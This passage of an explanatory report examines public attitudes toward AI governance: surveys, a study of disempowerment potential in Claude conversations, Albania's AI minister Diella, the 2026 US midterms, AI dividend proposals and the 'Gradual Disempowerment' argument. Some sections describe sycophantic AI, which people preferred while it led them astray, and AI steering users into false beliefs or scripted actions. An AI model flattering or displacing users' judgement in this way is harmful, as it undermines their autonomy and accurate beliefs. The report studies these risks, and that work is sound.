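Anthropic then asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. About a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who did not worry. In a group of 1,000 Americans, roughly 110 of the 560 worried people and 150 of the 440 others would expect significant disruption, so most of the people expecting it do not worry about dependency.

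Anthropic concludes that the fear is mostly about the future. But the pattern has at least two possible explanations, with opposite implications. Worried people may avoid relying on AI, in which case their reluctance does affect what they do. Or people may stop worrying once they rely on it, as status-quo bias would lead one to expect. Among Americans who use AI at work every day, 46% were worried, compared with 62% of those who never do, which fits either explanation. Researchers could test which is right by surveying the same people again a few years later.

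Expecting disruption from losing AI is also a poor measure of the harm that people fear. A programmer who would lose a day's work without AI may still think as clearly as ever. A student who has stopped forming her own opinions might hardly notice if it disappeared.

For most of 14 workplace tasks, a majority of respondents did not want AI involved in their own jobs. Three quarters thought AI did research as well as people or better, yet nearly half wanted no AI in that part of their work. As in the ninth Global Dialogue, people who thought AI competent did not necessarily want it to take over. But people were more willing to use AI for the tasks they thought it did well.

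About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home. Of this group, 74% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, slightly more than the 71% of all respondents. This suggests that heavy use does not make people content to let AI and its makers run things. These daily users did trust AI companies more than other Americans did, only 15% of whom trusted those companies to make decisions about how AI develops.

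### How often people leave their judgement to Claude

People may not know or admit how much they rely on AI, so records of what they do are more informative than interviews. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025.

They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI could wrongly persuade her that the forest is scrubland. It could pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature when that isn't her own view. Or she could ask it to write her public comment and submit a text that doesn't express what she thinks.

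A transcript rarely shows what somebody's real values are, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, or whether a conversation was the kind that could have such an effect. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable version rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user coming back to express regret.

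| Potential effect | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements left to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Personal decisions and actions left to the AI | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

The last column includes both moderate and severe cases. It is probably an underestimate, because people who regret taking Claude's advice may never tell Claude. Mild potential was much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each effect.

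The rate of moderate or severe potential also varied widely by topic. It was below 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of conversations, and around 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In these personal conversations, users asked Claude what to do or say, and many appeared to send the messages it wrote word for word. People thus seem to delegate most where their own values matter most, the reverse of what the surveys on government would suggest. One reason may be that people who ask Claude for personal advice can still ignore it.

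In its summary of the research, Anthropic attributes the pattern to people "voluntarily ceding" their agency and Claude obliging them, rather than to Claude overriding anyone. Users asked Claude for verdicts and scripts, and rarely objected to what it gave them.

They also tended to like the result. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". But users who had come to hold false beliefs still rated their conversations highly, presumably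 because they did not know the beliefs were false.

The evidence that people enjoy handing over decisions and regret it later is weaker than it sounds. Nobody asked the same users for a rating at the time and again afterwards. The low ratings come from conversations that the researchers chose partly because the user expressed regret. That made low ratings likely and left out people who followed Claude's advice and were glad they did.

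The definition also leaves out domination, which matters for AI government. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to an AI is not disempowering as long as it doesn't distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. By that standard Maria, the baker whose town depends on an AI, is not disempowered, although Pettit would call her dominated. The study therefore measures whether AI leads people away from their own values, not whether they are subject to its power.

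The behavior in these data closest to accepting an AI as a ruler is what the researchers call authority projection. In severe cases, users treated Claude as a sovereign or a god, asked its permission for everyday decisions, and in some conversations called it "Master". This occurred in about 1 in 3,900 conversations, but some of those were misclassified because the user was the master and Claude the servant, and others may have been role-play.

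Claude rated its own conversations, and most of the research took place inside Anthropic, though two of the four authors have outside affiliations. *Who's in Charge?* is a poster at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, so outside reviewers have presumably assessed the method, but they could not check the private conversations behind it. The researchers warn that the rates are not precise and might be quite different for other companies' systems.

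### Advice that people follow without checking

Researchers outside the AI companies have tested more directly whether people question what an AI tells them. In a 2025 trial with about 2,300 people in Britain, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues had participants discuss their health, career or relationships with a chatbot for 20 minutes. Three quarters of those who received advice later said they had followed it, though people may overstate how well they follow advice. The trial found no lasting benefit to wellbeing, as Sharma and colleagues note. It shows that people are willing to follow an AI's advice, but not that they fail to check it, since acting on sensible advice is not a mistake.

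An experiment by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, released in 2026, comes closer to isolating that failure. They gave people reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and let them consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly made right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Participants were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without an assistant when the AI was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Many of them must therefore have accepted wrong answers on puzzles they would otherwise have solved. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not eliminate the effect.

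People can also prefer an AI that challenges them less. In experiments reported in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became less willing to repair the relationship, yet rated its answers as better and trusted it more. These experiments independently support the pattern in the Claude ratings, with the advantage that participants were randomly assigned.

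People who pay a control premium to bet on themselves may still accept a machine's answers this readily because following advice does not feel like giving up control. A person who can reject an answer still has the last word, even if she never rejects one. A right to overrule an AI government could reassure people in the same way, as the small power to adjust forecasts did in Dietvorst's experiments, and they might use it just as rarely.

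### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his government. It had started that January as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal, where it helped people obtain official documents. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reported that Diella would now manage and award all public tenders, a long-standing source of corruption scandals. According to Tirana Times, Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

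His case for an AI minister was based on distrust of people. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes him as saying that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and does not fear reprisals, which he thought useful in a "country of cousins".

If Diella really awarded every contract, it would have a lot of power over public money. But the president's decree made Prime Minister Rama directly responsible for it, so he could presumably overrule it or switch it off. The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told the German broadcaster DW that the constitution does not provide for an AI minister, because a minister must be a physical person who answers to citizens. The government gave no details of how people supervise the system. A year after the appointment, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) still described Diella's role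 in tenders as unclear.

Albanians have never voted on Diella. They elected their parliament in May 2025, four months before Rama announced the appointment. Reporter.gr described the public reaction as mixed. Some people wrote on social media that even Diella would become corrupt in Albania and that the stealing would go on. These comments suggest, though less reliably than a survey would, that an incorruptible machine does little to reassure people who distrust the politicians in charge of it.

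Later events gave the sceptics some support. Prosecutors are investigating the state agency that developed Diella over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, a summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, indicates that the contract for Diella itself was not among the suspect ones. Even if an AI takes no bribes, its decisions can depend on people who do, such as those who control its data or write the conditions of a tender.

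The actress Anila Bisha, whose face and voice Diella uses, has also sued the government for €1 million. She says she agreed to appear as an assistant on the portal, not as a minister. Ta Nea reported that by March 2026 a court in Tirana had refused to suspend Diella immediately but had allowed the main case to continue. Telegrafi's *Bilanci njëvjeçar i Diellës*, a satirical column written in the minister's voice, jokes that Albania used to improve its machines and now improves its ministers, and saves on raw material by leaving out the human.

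Rama still defends the project. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he told the United Nations General Assembly on 25 September 2026 that Albania created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable.

Albanians use Diella for everyday business. In a video message delivered by the avatar and reported in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, the government claimed more than 3 million interactions, over 160,000 documents issued with Diella's help, and about 20,000 interactions a day with the newest version. These figures count interactions rather than people. On procurement, the government said only that Diella was contributing to a transformation of the system, which is much less than awarding every contract. Someone who uses Diella to get a certificate more quickly may well oppose letting it choose who builds the roads.

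### AI candidates in Brighton and Cheyenne

Two elections in 2024 gave voters a more direct choice. In the British general election that July, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in the Brighton Pavilion constituency as the human behind "AI Steve", a chatbot with his face and voice. Voters could question it at any hour and suggest policies. Local people would then score the suggestions, and Endacott promised to follow the results in parliament. He would have held the seat himself, because a computer program cannot be a member of parliament. AI Steve would have collected opinions but decided nothing. Endacott came last with 179 votes, about 0.3% of the total.

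Victor Miller offered to hand over far more when he ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming. He promised that VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen), a customised version of ChatGPT, would make the decisions and that he would carry them out. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a human being can hold the office, and OpenAI shut the chatbot down for breaking its rules against political campaigning. Miller stayed on the ballot under his own name and received 327 votes in the August primary, about 3%, too few to reach the final round.

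Miller's promise to follow VIC's decisions had no legal force, so he could have ignored them at any time. OpenAI removed VIC before Cheyenne voted, which showed how dependent an AI mayor could be on its supplier.

These results look very different from the polls, where 31% of British respondents favoured giving an algorithm seats in parliament and 41% of young American voters would have let AI control most public policy. This might mean that support disappears once people have to act on it.

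That conclusion would be too strong, because little-known independents usually get very few votes anyway. Voters who liked the idea of AI Steve could still have preferred a candidate with a chance of winning, and some of those who chose VIC may have been joking or protesting. A fairer test would compare many similar independents, only some of whom promised to follow an AI. Still, the two elections suggest that the support in the polls is too weak to make people abandon their usual candidates for an unknown one with an AI.

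### Why convenience is not consent to be governed

Most everyday delegation to AI is easier to take back than AI government would be. A man who lets an AI write his emails can write the next one himself. He may not be able to repair a friendship that the AI's wording ends, but he can stop using the AI without anyone's permission. His behaviour shows that he accepts advice, or at most decisions he can overrule. Even if he used AI all day, that would reveal little about whether he would accept a system he could never remove.

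Some people also use AI because they would lose too much by refusing. An employee whose company has built its work around an AI system can avoid it only by finding another job, and an Albanian who needs an official document has to use whatever system the state provides. Anthropic counted pressure to adopt AI among worries about autonomy. Heavy use can therefore be a sign of resignation as easily as of attraction, and usage figures don't show which.

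People who freely use AI, however enthusiastically, have agreed only to something that mainly affects themselves, while a law also binds people who never use it. A million people who each take a chatbot's advice have therefore not authorised it to make laws for others or even for themselves, just as people who trust a doctor's prescriptions have not voted for government by doctors. The same applies to the people in the Global Dialogues who trusted their chatbot but not their politicians.

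Everyday use can show how people behave when AI is available to them, which surveys about hypothetical governments cannot. People readily take its advice on matters they care deeply about, many do not check it, and their approval at the time is a poor guide to whether the advice served them well. This matters for any arrangement that relies on people to supervise an AI.

Governments could learn more by giving people a real choice. For example, a tax office could let everyone choose whether an AI or a human official decides their appeal, with the same waiting time and chance of success. If most people chose the AI, convenience could not explain it. The office could then make the AI faster by a day, a week or a month for different randomly chosen groups, and measure how much longer people would wait for a human to decide.

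## How these attitudes reach policy and public acceptance

People who dislike the prospect of a world run by AI can demand limits on it. Companies and governments can offer them a share of the wealth in the hope that they will accept such a world. Or their feelings may have little effect, because firms and ministries hand AI one decision after another and nobody asks the public about the overall result. The best evidence on demands for limits comes from the United States, where pollsters asked about AI throughout 2026 and voters elected a new Congress on 3 November.

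### American polls on risk, pace and superintelligence

Four of these polls were about AI's risks, its pace or superintelligence. Newsmax reported one by NBC News, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported one that the London research firm Public First ran for Politico. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covered a survey by the communications firm Bryson Gillette.

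| Poll | When and whom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News | February–March, 1,000 registered voters | 57% say AI's risks outweigh its benefits, 34% say the opposite |
| Politico and Public First | September, 2,064 adults online | 48% would pause AI development, 31% would continue |
| AP-NORC | September, 2,140 adults | 64% say AI is developing too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Bryson Gillette | September, 1,000 registered voters | 58% oppose companies building superintelligent AI |

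AP-NORC's figures deserve the most weight, because NORC recruits its panel by random sampling. But worry is more common than enthusiasm in all four polls.

Polls differ on how much people want to stop AI development, partly because their questions differ. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may still want a future run by AI, but ten years later, while someone who opposes building superintelligence may never want it. The Politico poll also ran just after current and former Anthropic employees had warned that AI could kill everyone, so respondents may have been unusually anxious. In that poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and another 46% saw a significant or moderate risk.

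None of these results shows how many people would refuse government by AI. The closest is an AP-NORC poll on what the US government should prioritise. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, while only about half rated promoting innovation that highly. Respondents gave nothing up by supporting human control, and their answer clearly conflicts only with permanent AI rule. Someone could give the same answer and still let an AI set the hospital budget, provided that parliament could reverse it.

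Young people's answers show why opinions of AI in general are a poor guide to opinions of AI government. In the NBC poll, AI's net favourability (the share who view it positively minus the share who view it negatively) was −44 among voters aged 18 to 34 and +2 among men over 50. AP-NORC also found that people under 30 were more concerned about AI than those over 60. Yet in the surveys about government, younger people were the most favourable to AI. They may fear for their jobs but think even less of politicians than of AI, or the polls may have reached different young people. Asking the same sample both questions would show which explanation is right.

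In the NBC poll, Republicans were 33% positive and 33% negative about AI, while Democrats were 20% positive and 56% negative. This partisan difference may help explain why young conservatives were more supportive than other young voters of letting an AI control most public policy, which distrust of politicians could not easily account for.

### Innovation, safety and who should be in charge

The wish for limits extends well beyond the United States. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in three respects:

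- whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation;
- whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules;
- whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

Respondents chose a proposal 12 percentage points more often when it aimed at safety. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points each.

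The 12-point figure understates the preference for safety. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. For the gap to reach 12 points overall, people must have chosen safety over innovation about 60% of the time when the aims differed, a clear but far from unanimous preference.

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. It was modest in India, and in China it could have been due to chance. People in Brazil slightly preferred rules developed by technology firms, and people in China preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg used online panels with quotas for age, gender and education, so differences between countries are less certain than the effects of the randomly varied features.

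Innovation is also a weak proxy for prosperity. No proposal mentioned incomes or cures, so the experiment shows which aim people tend to prefer but not how much wealth they would give up for it.

In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults about whom they would trust with powerful AI. The interviews took place in March and April 2025, through a panel run by RAND, an American research organisation. Even then, well before this year's alarm, 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable systems at 6 or more out of 10, and 48% gave it a 10.

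The survey then asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate such systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common answer. More than half of the other respondents picked one of the two partnerships.

This is surprising because 72% of the same sample rated American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. Many Americans apparently want their country to lead but don't trust its government to run the technology alone. Each extra point of importance that respondents gave to oversight raised their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%.

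Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. But respondents could also have chosen it because they trust nobody with such a system, or because they think nobody should operate it. If many did, the result is less encouraging for international oversight than the paper suggests. A follow-up question asking why they chose it would have been enough to find out.

### Distrust of AI and distrust of the companies that build it

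Bryson Gillette's question about *companies* building superintelligent AI combines two objections. A nurse might oppose it because she thinks a machine cleverer than people is dangerous whoever owns it. A shopkeeper might oppose it because he doesn't want a few billionaires to own such a machine, but accept one from a public laboratory. They give the same answer, but public ownership might satisfy the shopkeeper and not the nurse, who would support a ban.

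In the survey, 61% of those interviewed expected humans to keep little or no control over superintelligence if anyone built it. This suggests a worry about the machine itself, which would remain even if its owner were replaced.

The seven-country study also suggests that worry about the technology matters more to support for regulation than distrust of the firms. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a risk, but Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between support and trust in technology firms. If people wanted regulation mainly to restrain the firms, those who distrusted them should have wanted it more. A public deeply suspicious of the firms would probably also have preferred governments to write the rules by more than 3 points, unless it distrusted governments almost as much.

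Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, an opinion article in TIME, writes that most US voters do not trust AI companies' leaders to decide in society's best interests. Earlier surveys found that people trusted AI companies much less than they trusted the companies' chatbots, so anger at the companies does not mean that people reject everything they make.

A vignette experiment could separate the two objections by varying only who built and maintains an AI government.

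### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

Two political funding networks opposed each other over AI regulation in the congressional elections. Public First (not the London polling firm of the same name) favours stricter rules and gets some of its money from Anthropic. Its rival, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation, and its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

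| Network | Spending | Congressional candidates elected |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | more than $63 million | 10 of 17 |
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

The opponents of strict regulation backed more winners, but Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Competitive races are more informative. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

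However, White's totals reflect cryptocurrency spending more than AI spending. According to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, the crypto industry spent $64 million trying to defeat the Democrat Sherrod Brown in Ohio, but he won. That contest probably accounts for most of the money spent on the losing side.

Voters did not always reward politicians who wrote AI laws. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, lost a Democratic primary for a House seat in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote laws in California and Colorado, both won seats in November.

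In an NBC exit poll for the 2026 midterms, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, and that large majorities did not want one built in their community. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) connect this opposition with Democratic victories. Brown campaigned on it, as did Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas.

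AI probably did not decide who controls Congress, though. The president's party usually loses seats at midterm elections, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times points out. In its main account of the exit polls, CBS News (2026) attributes the Republican losses to the economy. Most Republicans also opposed a data centre near their home but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. To estimate AI's effect, researchers would have to compare Democrats who campaigned against data centres with those who did not, in districts with similar voting histories.

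Opposing data centres is also very different from opposing AI-managed prosperity. In CBS News polling earlier in the year, people worried about a data centre's effects on the environment and local resources. A farmer who fears for his water supply may not object to AI run from a data centre elsewhere. But voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were more opposed to a local data centre, so the objections are not only about local effects.

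### Why opinion has not produced a federal law

The public's wish for limits has had the most effect locally. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Mousicos noted a few days before the election that the country still had no federal AI laws, even though President Trump had met the leaders of the main AI companies in September.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in September to ban the development of superintelligence. The Blaze reports that Trump rejected the idea because he wants America to lead the AI race. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had already called for a ban in an open statement in October 2025. Its ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. This would make public support a formal condition of going ahead, and with 58% of voters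 opposed, that condition would not be met.

Procedure partly explains the lack of a law. A bill needs a majority in the House, in practice 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. A network that wants no regulation has to win at only one of these points to block a bill.

Voters who worry about AI also have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A politician who ignores the issue therefore loses few votes to the other side. The Democrats' campaign against technology companies may have changed this, but AP-NORC did its interviews before the election.

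Lawmakers may also want something different from their voters. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high levels of education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Most members of Congress belong to that group. Lundgren and Tallberg judge that American policy, which emphasises innovation and industry leadership, is the least consistent with public preferences, including those of Americans.

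Public opinion could still affect federal law. Some politicians backed with industry money have already moved away from the industry. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Representative Greg Casar, a member of the new House majority, wants protection from "AI billionaires" to be a top priority. But a Democratic Congress would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

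### Public funds, dividends and guaranteed jobs

A government could try to make people want AI by paying them a share of the proceeds, instead of limiting the technology. Sam Altman's *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), the most specific plan by a company leader, proposed that large companies pay 2.5% of their market value in shares each year, and that landowners pay 2.5% of the value of private land. An American Equity Fund would divide the proceeds among all adult citizens. Altman estimated that each of 250 million adults could receive about $13,500 a year within a decade. In April 2026 OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* again proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth.

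*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, relies on promises rather than taxes. An AI company would commit in advance to share any profits far beyond what companies normally earn, for example those exceeding 1% of the world's economic output. The promise is unlikely to cost the company anything, because it will probably never earn that much. If it did, payment would be harder to guarantee, since the company might by then be more powerful than the courts that should enforce the promise.

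Job guarantees have been proposed mostly by economists and politicians on the left, often before today's AI existed. In 2018, Senator Cory Booker introduced a bill to test guaranteed jobs in up to 15 areas of high unemployment. The AI industry has instead mainly proposed giving people income and ownership, although people in several surveys preferred guaranteed jobs to guaranteed income. That preference is difficult for the industry to meet because it can promise dividends from automation more credibly than it can promise jobs to the workers it replaces.

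A dividend, a job and a windfall payment also give people different kinds of security. Under Altman's plan, a citizen would have a legal right to share in the companies' growth. A guaranteed job would give her a wage, but the government would decide what counts as useful work. A windfall clause would leave the company with a large say in who benefits, unless the clause named them in advance.

### Whether such offers change minds

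Polls show that many people would like these policies, but not that the policies would make them like AI. Nobody seems to have run a vignette experiment in which only some respondents read that an AI system would pay them a dividend, so the evidence has to come from similar cases.

Data centres are the closest current example of how these attitudes affect public acceptance. In the earlier CBS News polling, more people thought a data centre would be good for local tax revenue than bad. Yet at the election, most voters did not want one nearby. People could see a material benefit and still object, though paying residents directly might have persuaded more of them than giving money to the town council.

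Direct payments can also reduce acceptance. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), asked 305 people in central Switzerland whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community, and 50.8% said yes. When the interviewers added that residents would receive compensation every year, acceptance fell to 24.6%. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that people who had been willing to accept the site as a civic duty were less willing to do it for money.

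An AI dividend might have the same effect if people saw it as a bribe, especially from companies they already distrust. The comparison is limited because hosting nuclear waste brings no benefit except the payment, while AI might also cure diseases. Still, it suggests that a dividend would be better described as a return on something people own, which is how many people in the surveys already think of AI wealth.

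People may not connect payments with AI. In *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang told Americans about automation's threat to jobs. They became more likely to expect job losses, but their support for policies such as a basic income did not change. If people don't want compensation more when they expect more job losses, offering it may not make them more willing to accept those losses.

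Once people start receiving a dividend from AI companies' profits, demand for limits on AI could weaken, even if the payments don't persuade anyone that AI is safe. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, and politicians who try to cut it face strong opposition. Someone who received $10,000 a year from AI companies' profits could expect to lose up to $1,000 if a safety law cut those profits by 10%.

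Money also replaces only some of what people fear losing. A dividend can make up for a lost salary, but it cannot restore a say in how the hospital budget is divided. In the British experiment on AI in public services, benefits raised trust in government while people felt less in control.

### How control could pass without a decision

Demands for limits and offers of money both assume that someone consults the public. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control without ever being consulted, even if no AI rebels and nobody plans a takeover. They start from the observation that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers and have to keep them reasonably content.

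The argument then runs roughly as follows.

1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at more and more kinds of work, including management and official decisions.
2. Competition forces the change on organisations that would rather keep their staff. A bank that employs people to check loans loses customers to one whose AI does it in seconds.
3. As wages shrink, companies and governments depend less on ordinary people and more on AI systems and their owners.
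4. People's usual means of pressure become weaker. A strike matters little if nobody needed the work, and a government that can run its offices and police with AI has less to fear from unhappy officials.
5. The losses reinforce each other. Companies use their wealth to influence laws, governments rely on AI to analyse those laws, and AI produces much of the news and conversation from which voters form their opinions.
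6. People find that they can no longer change course, because every institution they might use to regain control has itself stopped depending on them.

Suppose wage earners pay 60% of a government's revenue. A general strike then threatens more than half its budget, so ministers have to negotiate. If AI companies later pay 90%, the same strike threatens at most 10%. Voters still have the same legal rights, but one of the government's reasons to listen to them has almost disappeared.

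Handing decisions to AI doesn't require anyone to want AI rule at any step, and most of the steps look like convenience. People who follow a chatbot's advice without checking it have already taken a small step of this kind in their own lives. A ministry could move from taking AI advice to letting AI decide because its officials are busy, even if 80% of the public wants AI to stay under human control.

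The process could also make a dividend less secure, because the government in the example would have the money to pay every citizen generously but fewer reasons to keep doing so. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial test. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil wealth tended to make governments less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such general effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. The conditions under which a country becomes rich may therefore matter as much as the source of its money.

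### Objections to gradual disempowerment

One objection is that people would still own property and vote. Shareholders have a say in a company without working for it, and pensioners have great political influence though most no longer work. Defenders of the argument can reply that the courts and governments that enforce property rights and election results would also depend less on people. Pensioners are also the parents of today's workers, who expect to become pensioners themselves. This reply shows that property and votes are less secure protection than they look, but not that they would fail. Rich democracies have long protected people who produce little.

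Economists can also object that people would keep some work even if AI were better at everything, because it would make economic sense to use AI where its advantage is largest and people elsewhere (the principle of comparative advantage). But that work might not pay enough to live on, and a government might not depend on it.

A more hopeful objection is that if everyone had a loyal AI adviser, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help millions of people act together. But loyalty to one user can make the common problem worse. For example, an AI that serves a bank's owners will correctly tell them to replace their loan officers before their competitors do. Much depends on whether AI improves people's ability to reach and enforce agreements faster than it intensifies competition between them.

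People could also notice the change and legislate against it. American polls show that people have noticed, and the restrictions on data centres show that they can act. The argument's defenders would point to Trump's stated reason for not slowing down, that China would gain an advantage. This is the same competitive pressure the paper describes, but between countries instead of banks. International rules could ease it, and people in five of the seven countries in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment preferred such rules. The exceptions were the United States and China, whose agreement would matter most.

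A final objection is that power would pass to the people who own the AI, not to AI itself. The early steps of the argument are compatible with this, since a government that depends on a few companies has a strong reason to please their owners. Most citizens would lose about as much influence either way, but the remedy would differ. Breaking up the companies or sharing their ownership could help against a small group of owners, but it would not stop a thousand smaller firms from replacing people to compete.

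The paper makes an argument without measuring anything, so it gives no good basis for estimating how likely the outcome is. But its steps can be checked. A finance ministry could publish the share of its revenue that comes from wages, and an agency could record how often its officials overturn an AI's recommendation. If both numbers fell for years while people's legal rights stayed the same, that would be evidence for the argument.

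Such records would also give the public something to respond to. A town can reject a data centre when the developer applies for planning permission. The public has no similar opportunity to object when a tax office's staff stop reading the AI recommendations they sign, because that change requires no permit or public meeting.
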